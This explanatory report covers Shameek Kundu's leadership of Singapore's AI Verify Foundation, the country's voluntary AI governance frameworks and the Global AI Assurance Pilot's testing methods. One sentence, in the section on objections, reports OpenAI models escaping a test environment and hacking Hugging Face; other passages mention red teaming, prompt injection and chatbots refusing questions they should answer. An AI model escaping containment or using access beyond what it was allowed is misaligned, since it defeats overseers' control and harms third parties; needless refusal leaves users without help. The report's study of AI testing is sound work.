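# Shameek Kundu on Singapore's AI governance and international cooperation

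## Who Shameek Kundu is and what the AI Verify Foundation does

Shameek Kundu is a data and AI executive who headed Singapore's AI Verify Foundation from August 2024 until September 2025. The foundation is a not-for-profit body that develops ways of testing AI systems. While leading it, Kundu thought the way to find out whether AI deserves trust was to test the real applications people rely on. Singapore's role was to build the tools for these tests and a market of firms that could run them.

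The Foundation belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that writes Singapore's AI guidance for companies. The guidance is voluntary, and Singapore has no single law covering AI in every sector. A company that wants to persuade customers its AI is sound therefore needs its own evidence, most obviously from tests.

### Models, applications and assurance

A model is the trained AI itself, such as the large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) behind a chatbot. An application is the whole product that a company builds on a model, including the model, the company's data, its instructions to the model, the safeguards around it and the people who use it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application to use, such as a hospital or a bank.

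An application can fail even when the model it uses is good. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise patient records. The model may do very well on general tests of summarising and still omit a drug allergy that a nurse noted in local shorthand. Or the software around the model may fetch the wrong patient's file, making even an accurate summary useless. Only a test of the hospital's own application would catch either fault.

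Kundu argued for testing at this level because "the stakes are much higher" once companies move "from chatbots and personal productivity to real-life use cases", as quoted in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025). He made the remark at the end of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, an early 2025 project that paired deployers of generative AI with specialist testers. The pilot was an attempt to find out whether anyone yet knows how to test applications well, which is a harder question than why they need testing.

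Testers commonly use two methods, benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. It lets people compare systems, but it covers only what its makers thought to ask. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. This can reveal unexpected failures, though two teams attacking the same system may find quite different ones. IMDA ran a large red-teaming exercise with the organisation Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*, more than 350 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages.

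Both methods serve the broader activity of AI assurance, which means testing and checking an AI system to give others justified confidence that it works as claimed. Private testing teaches a developer about the product, but it becomes assurance only when a customer or regulator can also rely on the result.

### From a bank to a testing company

Before Kundu took a public job building a market for AI tests, he worked for a likely buyer of them and then for a seller. He spent more than 11 years at the bank Standard Chartered, seven of them as chief data officer, and left in 2020, according to Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025). He was then chief strategy officer and head of financial services at TruEra, a Californian startup that made software for testing and monitoring AI. The data company Snowflake bought TruEra in 2024. This history probably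 shaped his interest in the market as well as the tools, though that is an inference.

Alongside these jobs, Kundu helped to write and discuss rules for AI, mostly non-binding ones. The Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Shameek Kundu* (2025), lists him among the writers of the FEAT guidelines, in which the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, set out principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms. He also sat on the Singapore government's advisory council on AI and data ethics and co-chaired the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Another profile, *Shameek Kundu*, on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also mentions his involvement in the Bank of England's AI Public Private Partnership. Principles like FEAT leave open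 how a bank would show that it meets them, and the Foundation works on that problem.

Kundu took over the Foundation in August 2024 and became chief AI officer of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank on 23 September 2025. Lee Wan Sie succeeded him, and the AI Verify Foundation (2026) named Lee as executive director in its account of that year's first community event. These dates limit what anyone can credit to Kundu. When he arrived, the Foundation was more than a year old and Singapore's framework for generative AI was already out. The scheme for accrediting AI testers came after he left.

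### IMDA, the Foundation and the toolkit

AI Verify is a testing framework with accompanying software. IMDA developed both in consultation with companies including Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS, and released them in May 2022 for an international pilot. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023 to develop the toolkit further and gather a community of testers around it.

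IMDA created a separate body because methods of testing AI were still immature and the expertise was scattered across companies and universities. At the same time, it opened the toolkit's code to the public so that outsiders could add their own tests, such as ones for a single industry. According to the launch announcement in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), the Foundation's tasks are to foster a community that contributes to testing tools and standards, to offer neutral ground for collaboration, and to promote AI testing through education and outreach.

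IMDA owns the Foundation outright and is also one of its premier members, who set its strategic direction. At the launch, the other six premier members were Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investment company Temasek. By July 2025, Dell, the testing company Resaro and Amazon's cloud business AWS had joined and Aicadium was no longer listed, bringing the total to nine, including IMDA. The number of general members had grown from more than 50 to more than 180.

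Several of these companies sell the AI that the Foundation's tools are supposed to examine. There is a decent case for including them, since they know how their systems fail and a test is of little use if no company will run it. But developers with a say over the tests also have a reason to prefer ones their products pass. *The Evolution of Singapore's AI Verify Episode I*, a podcast by the World Privacy Forum, an American privacy group, concedes that some listeners might question the "deep collaboration with industry" and might find "building the plane as it flies" rushed or risky. It still presents the project as influential and as a real-world example of governance by trial and revision. One of the episode's guests was the co-chief executive of Resaro, so the podcast is partly an insider's account.

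### How the toolkit tests for fairness

The AI Verify framework rests on 11 principles that Singapore drew from international practice, including transparency, safety, accountability and human oversight. It checks them through technical tests, in which software measures how the model behaves, and process checks, in which the company produces documents to show that it took certain steps. Only fairness, explainability (being able to say what drove a decision) and robustness (coping with unexpected input) have technical tests. Process checks covered all 11 principles by the 2023 launch. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, which describes the earlier pilot version in detail, shows no assessment for security, data governance, or social and environmental well-being.

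Fairness shows how the two kinds of check work together. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications. The bank first names the attribute it is worried about, such as sex. The software then compares the model's decisions with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer about whether each applicant would repay.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. Among applicants who would repay, the approval rate is 100% for both sexes, so the gap is zero. Among all applicants, the model approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. Both calculations are right, and each matches something people mean by fairness, so the bank has to choose between them. The toolkit has a guided decision tree to help with the choice and runs the calculations with existing open-source libraries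 such as Fairlearn and AIF360.

The process check requires documents showing that the bank had a strategy for choosing a fairness measure suited to the application's purpose, and that its list of sensitive attributes is consistent with the law and the company's values. This is sensible, because a bank could otherwise run several measures and report the most flattering one. But the check is fairly blunt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final report states whether the required documents are present. A thoughtful document and a superficial one could therefore look much the same in the report.

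### What the toolkit could not do

The 2022 framework allowed for thresholds, the values at which a result would count as good enough, but did not set any. IMDA reasoned that AI and the methods for testing it were changing too fast, and planned to collect suitable values as more companies used the toolkit. In the loan example, the report would therefore give the 20-point gap, and readers would have to decide whether it was acceptable. This is because AI Verify deliberately does not set ethical standards, but lets a company back up its own claims about a system. The 2023 fact sheet states plainly that AI Verify does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias.

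The toolkit also could not test generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It handled common models that sort cases into classes or predict a number, mostly from tables or images. The toolkit can check a lending model's yes or no against a known outcome, but a chatbot can answer the same question in many acceptable wordings and many bad ones, so there is no column of correct answers to compare them with. By the time the Foundation opened in June 2023, ChatGPT had made generative AI the kind most companies were asking about.

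IMDA and the Foundation have since filled much of that gap. The Foundation released Project Moonshot, open-source software for evaluating large language models and the applications built on them, both before and after they go into use. In May 2025, during Kundu's term, IMDA extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI.

AI Verify had another weakness that software could not fix. It was a self-assessment, which companies ran in-house on their own systems. That kept their code and data private and probably made them more willing to take part, but it also meant that they were checking their own claims. A customer who doubts a company's claim has little reason to trust that company's check of it. Outside testers can address this problem.

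The idea of a market for AI assurance predates Kundu's term. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA hoped the pilot version of AI Verify would bring together system owners who needed tests, technology companies that built them, advisers who supported testing and certification, and researchers. A government discussion paper of June 2023 named third-party assurance as one of six things a trusted generative AI industry would need. Under Kundu, the foundation put the idea into practice on live products. His official biography from April 2025 describes the job as building up both open-source testing tools and "AI assurance providers", and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists the foundations of a "viable assurance market" among the pilot's intended outcomes.

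### What Kundu said in public, and when

Kundu spoke often at Singapore's technology conferences, but few of his remarks are on record. He appeared at two editions of ATxAI, a government-backed AI conference, while still at TruEra. IMDA's *ATxAI 2023* (2023) lists him as a speaker, and IMDA's *ATxAI 2024* (2024) lists him on a panel about tools and standards for generative AI, with the chair of the ISO/IEC committee that writes international AI standards. Kundu was therefore part of the international discussion on standards before he joined the Foundation.

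Two undated speaker profiles, TechLaw.Fest's *Mr Shameek Kundu* and Singapore FinTech Festival's *Shameek Kundu*, list him as the Foundation's executive director, which suggests he appeared at these events during his term. According to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Shameek Kundu* (2025), he gave a talk on testing real-world generative AI systems at the ATxSummit of 28 and 29 May 2025. All these listings show where Kundu spoke and sometimes on what subject, but not what he argued.

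Kundu's direct quotations on testing date from around the time of that summit, where the Foundation and IMDA released the pilot's findings. They include the remark to Damazo-Santos about higher stakes and a comment in The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily, that the technology is "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The newspaper also reported a joint statement from IMDA and the Foundation that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. It paraphrased Kundu as saying that the human touch was needed for now and that the technology might improve. A podcast interview followed in June 2025.

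Kundu's latest statements, made on LinkedIn around his move to Abu Dhabi, are mostly personal. He called the Foundation job the "most meaningful stint of my career so far" and described its focus as testing "real-world, live AI use cases", as Shapefin reported. CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) quoted him as "excited, but also slightly nervous" about the new post. Most other accounts of his aims come from third-person biographies and unsigned statements by IMDA and the Foundation. Kundu presumably agreed with the statements made while he ran the Foundation, but he may not have written any of them.

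## The 2024 generative AI framework and the choice of guidance before law

Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, Singapore's main guidance on the technology, on 30 May 2024, before Kundu's term began. The framework does not list Kundu as a contributor. One of its nine parts calls for independent testing, which the Foundation tried on real products during his term.

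IMDA and the Foundation wrote the framework together. It extends guidance that Singapore first issued in 2019 for older kinds of AI, which mostly make predictions from past data. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) sets out nine "dimensions":

- **Accountability:** who answers to users for each part of an AI product.
- **Data:** the quality of training data, and the use of personal and copyrighted material.
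- **Trusted development and deployment:** good safety practice, with disclosure similar to a food label.
- **Incident reporting:** telling the right people about failures and fixing them.
- **Testing and assurance:** checks by third parties, eventually to common standards.
- **Security:** protection against new kinds of attack on models.
- **Content provenance:** ways to show where content came from, such as digital watermarks.
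- **Safety and alignment research:** work on making models follow human intentions and values.
- **AI for public good:** wider access, better public services, training for workers and lower energy use.

Much of this is an agenda for governments and the industry as a whole, so a company looking for instructions has to work some of them out for itself.

### What the framework asks of a company

Imagine a travel insurer that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its policies. The insurer rents a language model from a developer and runs the chatbot on a cloud provider's computers. The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers cancellation because of an existing illness. She cancels her trip and loses the money.

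Under the accountability dimension, the companies involved should have divided responsibility before this happened, according to how much each controls. The idea comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs there. The developer would probably answer for how it trained the model, and the insurer for the policy documents and instructions it gave the chatbot. If the insurer had instead downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, it would have more control and presumably more responsibility. Under the framework, deployers should get such models from reputable platforms, in case someone has tampered with them. The framework leaves the finer details for later, with model developers expected to take the lead.

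For harms that do not fit any division of responsibility agreed in advance, the framework suggests indemnities, insurance and more flexible laws. Several developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already begun to cover certain risks, such as copyright claims over the use of their products. The framework also raises no-fault insurance, which pays out whoever is to blame, as an idea for further study, though none of these measures gives the insurer's customer a right to compensation.

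The incident reporting dimension starts before anyone is harmed. The insurer should give outside researchers a way to report flaws, and the researchers should give it time to fix them before they publish, which is usually 90 days for ordinary software. A researcher might have noticed, for example, that the chatbot invents cover for existing illnesses. Once the customer has lost her money, the insurer should report the error through an internal process and correct it, and in serious cases might also notify the public and the government. But the framework does not define a serious case or set a deadline. The insurer could decide that one wrong answer is too minor to report, even if the chatbot has given the same answer to hundreds of people.

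The framework covers both how to test and who should do it. Under its proposals, outside testers would start with the benchmarks developers already use and move towards shared methods and international standards. These testers should be independent and could eventually be accredited. The insurer might hire a firm to ask the chatbot several hundred questions about its actual policies, some of them awkwardly worded, and check the answers against the policy documents. This would probably catch the error about illness. But according to the framework, benchmarking and red teaming "fall far short" of a robust assessment, so a good result would not rule out other errors.

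If the insurer ignores all of this, the framework provides no penalty. The customer would have to rely on ordinary law.

### The laws that still apply

Although the framework is voluntary, the insurer still has other legal duties. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament in May 2026 that courts can apply contract law and tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, to harm from language models. The MP Cai Yinzhou had asked about harm that occurs even though a company took reasonable precautions. This is a hard case because a negligence claim usually requires showing that someone was careless. The ministry was still studying whether the law leaves gaps.

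Other laws cover particular harms. In October, MDDI (2025) listed the Personal Data Protection Act among the broad laws that already apply to AI. That act would matter if the chatbot leaked the customer's medical details. In July, MDDI (2026) said that police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams and that employers who use AI tools will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act. Parliament has also passed an act against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing election candidates. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, describes these laws in *Assurance as Infrastructure* as a "dense baseline" that Singapore has in place of a horizontal AI act.

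The distinction between guidance and law can also be unclear. In July 2026 Singapore's privacy regulator issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI. The newspaper Tabla reported that insurers and other companies may not refuse service to customers who decline to have their data used for AI training. GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* describes the guidelines as advisory, but they give the regulator's reading of a binding act, so a company that disregards them is taking a legal risk.

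### The case for guidance first

The basic argument for starting with guidance is that rules written before people understand a technology may be wrong. They might require a test that does not work, or leave out uses that turn out to be dangerous. Guidance is easier to revise, and experience with it can inform a later law.

Singapore officials have argued for testing voluntary measures before turning to law. The government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 revision of the National AI Strategy, promises to legislate "where necessary and effective" but says it is useful to "first test our assumptions" through voluntary frameworks and other measures. In July, MDDI made a similar point, saying that guidelines for particular sectors give regulators feedback for future policy. In a Reuters interview carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding 'nutrition labels'*,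 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore might begin with a voluntary labelling scheme for AI products and "see how effective these kinds of labels are" before going further.

Heng made a broader case at the 2024 launch. The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* quotes him as saying, "With the right guard rails in place, we create conditions to innovate safely." That is a reason to have guard rails, but not a reason to choose guidance over law.

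Kundu does not appear to have said publicly whether Singapore should pass an AI law. His view that people should not blindly trust the technology is a reason to test it, which supporters and opponents of a law could both accept.

The state of testing does give the government a good reason to wait. A law requiring the insurer to show that its chatbot is accurate would need an agreed way to measure accuracy. *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, an opinion article from Singapore Law Watch, also argues that effective regulation needs objective ways to measure whether companies meet standards. Such measures were immature for generative AI in 2024. But this justifies delaying only the rules that depend on tests. A government can require companies to report serious incidents, or to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, without waiting for better benchmarks.

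The EU chose to legislate early. Its AI Act applies across sectors, with duties that depend on a system's risk. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident, such as a death or major damage to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it. Singapore's framework describes this duty, but only as a reference point. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). The travel insurer's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, so the heaviest duties would not apply to it. The EU has also had to revise its law. A text from the Council of the EU calls for targeted amendments to address "certain implementation challenges". Singapore's officials could take this as a warning about legislating early, though it also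 shows that a legislature can correct a law after passing it.

### Three objections

Careless companies need guidance most but are the least likely to follow it voluntarily. Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* finds it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough, given the risks of some applications. Defenders can reply that careless companies still face lawsuits and may lose business to competitors with better evidence. This works fairly well when a bank can demand test results before choosing a supplier. It works less well for the insurer's customer, who may not think the price of a holiday is worth a lawsuit and can't know that other people received the same wrong answer.

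Critics can also point out that nobody enforces the framework across the economy. In February 2026 Cai asked how the ministry would audit models for compliance with it. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and did not describe an audit. In May another MP, Sylvia Lim, asked what would turn the separate framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) named no trigger. In July the ministry gave a little more detail, saying that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. These factors are sensible, but a company cannot tell from them when guidance will become law.

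The government argues that risks differ by sector, so the regulators who know each sector should manage them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, for example, has consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial firms. This approach works reasonably well for an insurer or a hospital, which already has a regulator. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot that people use for everything from homework to medical advice.

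The third objection is that a deployer may be unable to find or fix dangers in the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). No deployer's checks would have prevented this, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. The 2024 framework noted a lack of tests for dangerous capabilities and said policymakers could define risk thresholds above which models would need extra oversight, but it set no thresholds itself.

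Teo has since called AI companies' own safeguards insufficient. She said in October that malicious users can get around them by switching to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). She also said that no country can deal with AI safety alone. Singapore evaluates models through its AI Safety Institute and brings researchers together to agree on priorities. This approach may be realistic for a small country with limited influence over foreign developers, but it leaves Singapore dependent on what those developers and larger governments do.

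### Agents, labels and signs of firmer rules

In January 2026, Singapore released a framework for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The government describes it as the first such guidance from any government. Under the framework, companies should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can access. If a travel insurer let its chatbot pay claims, an employee might have to approve payments above a certain amount.

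The agent framework is also voluntary. Asked in August whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred to its July answer. The tone became somewhat firmer in the autumn. Teo said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The next day, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that her colleague Tan Kiat How had said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). In these reports, none of the three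 announced a binding rule.

The labelling proposal moved faster. The 2024 framework had suggested "food labels" describing a model's training data, test results and known risks. In May 2026 Teo said the government was talking to technology companies about "nutrition labels" for consumer applications. By 20 July, IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* had set out a voluntary version for chatbots. A chatbot "info card" should explain what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, how it handles users' data, and how to report a problem.

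To meet the minimum, the card needs only one substantive statement in each of the four areas, and the chatbot should show a short safety statement and a link to the card at first use. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before important decisions would count as substantive, but "We take safety seriously" would not. The insurer could meet the minimum in a few sentences, without publishing any test results. Its customer would have had a useful warning but would not have known how often the chatbot was wrong about cover.

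Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe have said they intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months. This is a fairly loose commitment. In September the MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would require disclosure for sensitive uses, such as those involving children or healthcare. MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the factors from its July answer.

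Singapore's guidance is getting more specific but is still not binding. The law firm Mayer Brown similarly found a "sharper emphasis on practical controls" but no comprehensive AI statute in *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026). In its May strategy update, the government committed to "assessing the need" for a law covering AI across sectors. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. Many of aviation's rules are compulsory, so if she meant the comparison literally, at least some of today's guidance will eventually become law.

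## The Global AI Assurance Pilot: testing AI applications in use

In a June 2025 podcast interview with Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, Kundu again argued for testing whole applications, rather than models alone, in the particular hospital or bank that uses them. The Foundation and IMDA had just tried this in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the best-documented project of Kundu's term.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which is unsigned, adds that how reliable an application needs to be depends on its use. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal help desk can.

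### How the pilot worked

Singapore announced the pilot in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in France. In MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, the ministry called the pilot a testbed for finding good ways to test generative AI applications and hoped it would shape future standards.

The pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Some companies found their own partners, and the Foundation introduced others to theirs. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the US. They covered ten industries, including healthcare, banking and technology. The organisers published the findings that May.

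Every application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video). It had to be in use or being prepared for use, which ruled out demonstrations. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the application itself. Checking a company's documents, which makes up much of the AI Verify framework, did not count.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most were fairly cautious uses of AI. Twelve served a company's own staff, and 12 had a human in the loop who could check or overrule the output. Only three used a language model to direct an agent.

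Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. At least 15 of the 17 prioritised inaccurate or incomplete answers. At least nine prioritised unsafe content, and the same number prioritised breaches of rules specific to their use. The pairs then had to turn each worry into something they could measure:

| Deployer | Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | Chatbot for travellers | Refusing questions it should answer | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
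| Standard Chartered | Draft emails from wealth managers to clients | Inaccuracy | Rates of invented and contradictory statements |
| Synapxe | Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for how well the chatbot blocks requests outside its policy |
| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether key names, dates and amounts are present and correct |

### The hospital and the hiring tool

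Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application to summarise reports on tissue samples and on colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. The application used a fine-tuned Claude model to extract facts such as the number and size of polyps, growths that can become cancerous. It then followed American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination. An error could harm a patient, so the hospital was mainly concerned that the application got the facts right and followed the guidelines.

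The hospital also had doubts about its existing test, a popular open-source score for the quality of summaries. It wanted automatic scoring good enough that staff would not have to check every summary by hand. But a general score may weight every fact equally, and a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. A summary with seven of eight facts right might therefore score almost 90% and still be dangerous.

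SoftServe, the consulting company that tested the application, looked at the facts and the recommendation separately. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) sets out the method:

1. The hospital prepared about 100 old reports with patients' identities removed. Its team and medical experts worked out the correct facts and recommendation for each.
2. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application gave eight key facts in a fixed format, which a simple program could read.
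3. SoftServe's program compared each fact with the experts' answer, and then did the same for the recommendation.
4. The program also checked that the facts agreed with each other. If the application found no adenomas, a common type of polyp, it should not have given a size for the largest one.
5. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as a program and ran the application's facts through it, to see whether the recommendation really followed from them.

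The work took the two teams around 30 hours. They kept the scores confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the application was. But they disclosed that it sometimes reached the right recommendation based on a wrong fact.

Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either many polyps or one large one, and a patient has both. The application could misread the size and still recommend the right date, because the number of polyps alone called for an early examination. A test that checked only the final recommendation would count this as a success. For a patient with a single large polyp, the same mistake could delay the next examination by years.

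Parts of the test also needed improvement. SoftServe's program left out some unusual cases. The testers also reported that extracting facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than asking for them all at once, but they had used the one-at-a-time method to prepare the reference answers, which gave it an advantage.

A sample of 100 is also small for a medical tool. Even if the application had made no mistakes, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%, since a system that fails on 3% of reports has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. The case study says that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real reports and suggests that measuring real-world accuracy would take 1,000. Medical experts, whose time was already hard to get, would then have to label roughly ten times as many reports.

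Testing for bias in hiring required a different method. MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, makes a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races and gave them identical answers. Every candidate should have received the same score, so no expert had to decide what the right score was.

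Fairly AI then calculated impact ratios, which compare each group's results with those of the best-scoring group, and set 80% as the minimum. If 50% of the male profiles and 42% of the female ones received a high score, the ratio would be 84% and the tool would pass. The 80% rule is a rule of thumb in American employment law, but it is lenient for a test in which the candidates gave identical answers. The case study gives no scores for this tool either.

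### What the testers learned

The pilot's main lesson was that the right test depends on what the application is for. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. CheckMate, which runs a service for checking suspected scams, worried that attackers would trick it into calling a fraudulent message genuine. A general safety test would probably miss both problems.

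Even a standard measure can have more than one meaning. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean that an application's documents support its answer, or only that they do not contradict it. If an airport chatbot invents opening hours for a lounge that its documents never mention, its answer fails on the stricter meaning but passes on the looser one. Someone who knows the airport has to decide which meaning matters.

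Ready-made test data rarely fit for much the same reason. A public benchmark has no questions about a company's own documents or customers. Only five of the 17 applications were tested with benchmarks, and testers in 13 cases had trouble finding or making suitable data. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports that the health chatbot's testers also found fixed test sets inadequate for applications whose use changes with the context.

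Many testers therefore made their own data. For Changi Airport, Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and used a language model to write large numbers of questions they might ask. For Tookitaki, Resaro took 100 ordinary queries, removed some values and made some numbers wrong. Such methods produce a lot of data cheaply, but they can still miss problems that the testers don't foresee and their models don't generate tests for.

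The hospital's lucky recommendations show why testers should check intermediate steps as well as final answers. The same problem arises with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model answers from them. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which grew out of the pilot, warns that an application can answer correctly even after fetching irrelevant documents. The answer may have come from the model's training data instead, in which case it would be out of date once the company changed its policy.

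Deployers may be reluctant to open up their systems for this kind of test. In Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, the maker of an investment research assistant says intellectual property and lack of time limited what it could expose, but accepts that testing a system's internal components makes faults easier to diagnose.

Most of the pairs also used a language model as a judge to grade the application's answers, because people cannot read tens of thousands of them. But an AI judge may give longer answers higher grades, or grade the same answer differently on different runs, so human experts need to grade a sample and compare their grades with the judge's. They should check which answers the judge gets wrong as well as how often it agrees with them. If experts find five dangerous answers among 100, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five dangerous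 answers.

Kundu's warning in The Straits Times against blind trust therefore applies to AI judges too, but human checking takes a lot of work. According to the Foundation, people widely accepted that experts should be involved early but underestimated how much work the experts would have to do.

### How strong the evidence is

The pilot provides good evidence about the practical problems of testing but much weaker evidence about how well testing works. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more confident in their products, or more interested in testing, than most companies. One of them, Standard Chartered, was Kundu's former employer.

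The organisers wrote the main report and did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but as a result the organisers could not say how many applications did well. The report also includes articles by some of the testers about methods they sell. Guardrails AI wrote in favour of simulation testing, and PwC described the benefits and risks of AI judges.

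Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, partly because deciding what to test had taken so much time. Unique says small samples reduced the statistical significance of the results and that scores were hard to interpret without comparable baselines.

Rare failures require far larger tests. Catching a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, assuming each prompt is independent. The Guardrails AI article puts the number at about 10,000, but the chance of seeing the failure at least once in that many prompts is only 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. IMDA repeated the lower figure in the Starter Kit, so a company that relied on it could be far too confident in its test results.

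The pilot also did not establish whether two testers would reach the same verdict on the same application. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but PRISM Eval attacked it while Guardrails AI simulated travellers, so their results could not be used to check each other. Some participants wanted standards that would make results consistent across testers.

A pilot of this kind also could not show that testing reduced harm. That would require, at a minimum, error rates from before and after the companies fixed what the testers found. Better evidence would compare harm from tested and untested applications. The organisers published neither, and the pilot was probably too short to produce that comparison.

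### The Starter Kit and Project Moonshot

IMDA released a draft of the Starter Kit for consultation alongside the pilot's findings in May 2025. Version 1.0 followed in January 2026, after Kundu left. The kit is voluntary and adds technical detail to the 2024 framework's section on testing. IMDA calls the pilot a "rich source of insights" for the kit, and also drew on workshops, research and feedback from more than 60 companies.

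A company using the kit first chooses which of five risks apply to its application: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The draft covered all of these except biased decisions, which IMDA added later. The company then decides what score is good enough and tests the application's output. It can also test the application's components, especially if the results are poor or the stakes are high. As a rough guide, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

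IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. A customer therefore needs to know what the company counted as a pass, as with the original AI Verify toolkit.

The Foundation is gradually adding the kit's tests to Project Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A developer connects a system, picks a risk, chooses how many prompts to send and gets a grade from A to E. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* demonstrates this with a test for data disclosure, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

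This is convenient, but the grade does not cover every risk. IMDA itself points out that generic benchmarks will not cover data leaks, because sensitive data differs between applications. An A on a ready-made test would therefore not show that a hospital's chatbot keeps patient records private.

### The sandbox and AI agents

On 7 July 2025 the Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Siew (2025) reported in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that it would also cover AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts malicious instructions into the text an application reads. Kundu still headed the Foundation, but Teo made the public case for the sandbox. She said people would not use home appliances or vehicles that nobody had properly tested, yet they encountered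 untested AI applications every day.

Agents make it even more important to test intermediate steps. An accounting agent might read an invoice, look up the supplier, choose an account and record a payment. If it picks the wrong supplier, the books may still balance. Testers need a record of each step to catch this error. They also need a copy of the system where test payments don't move real money.

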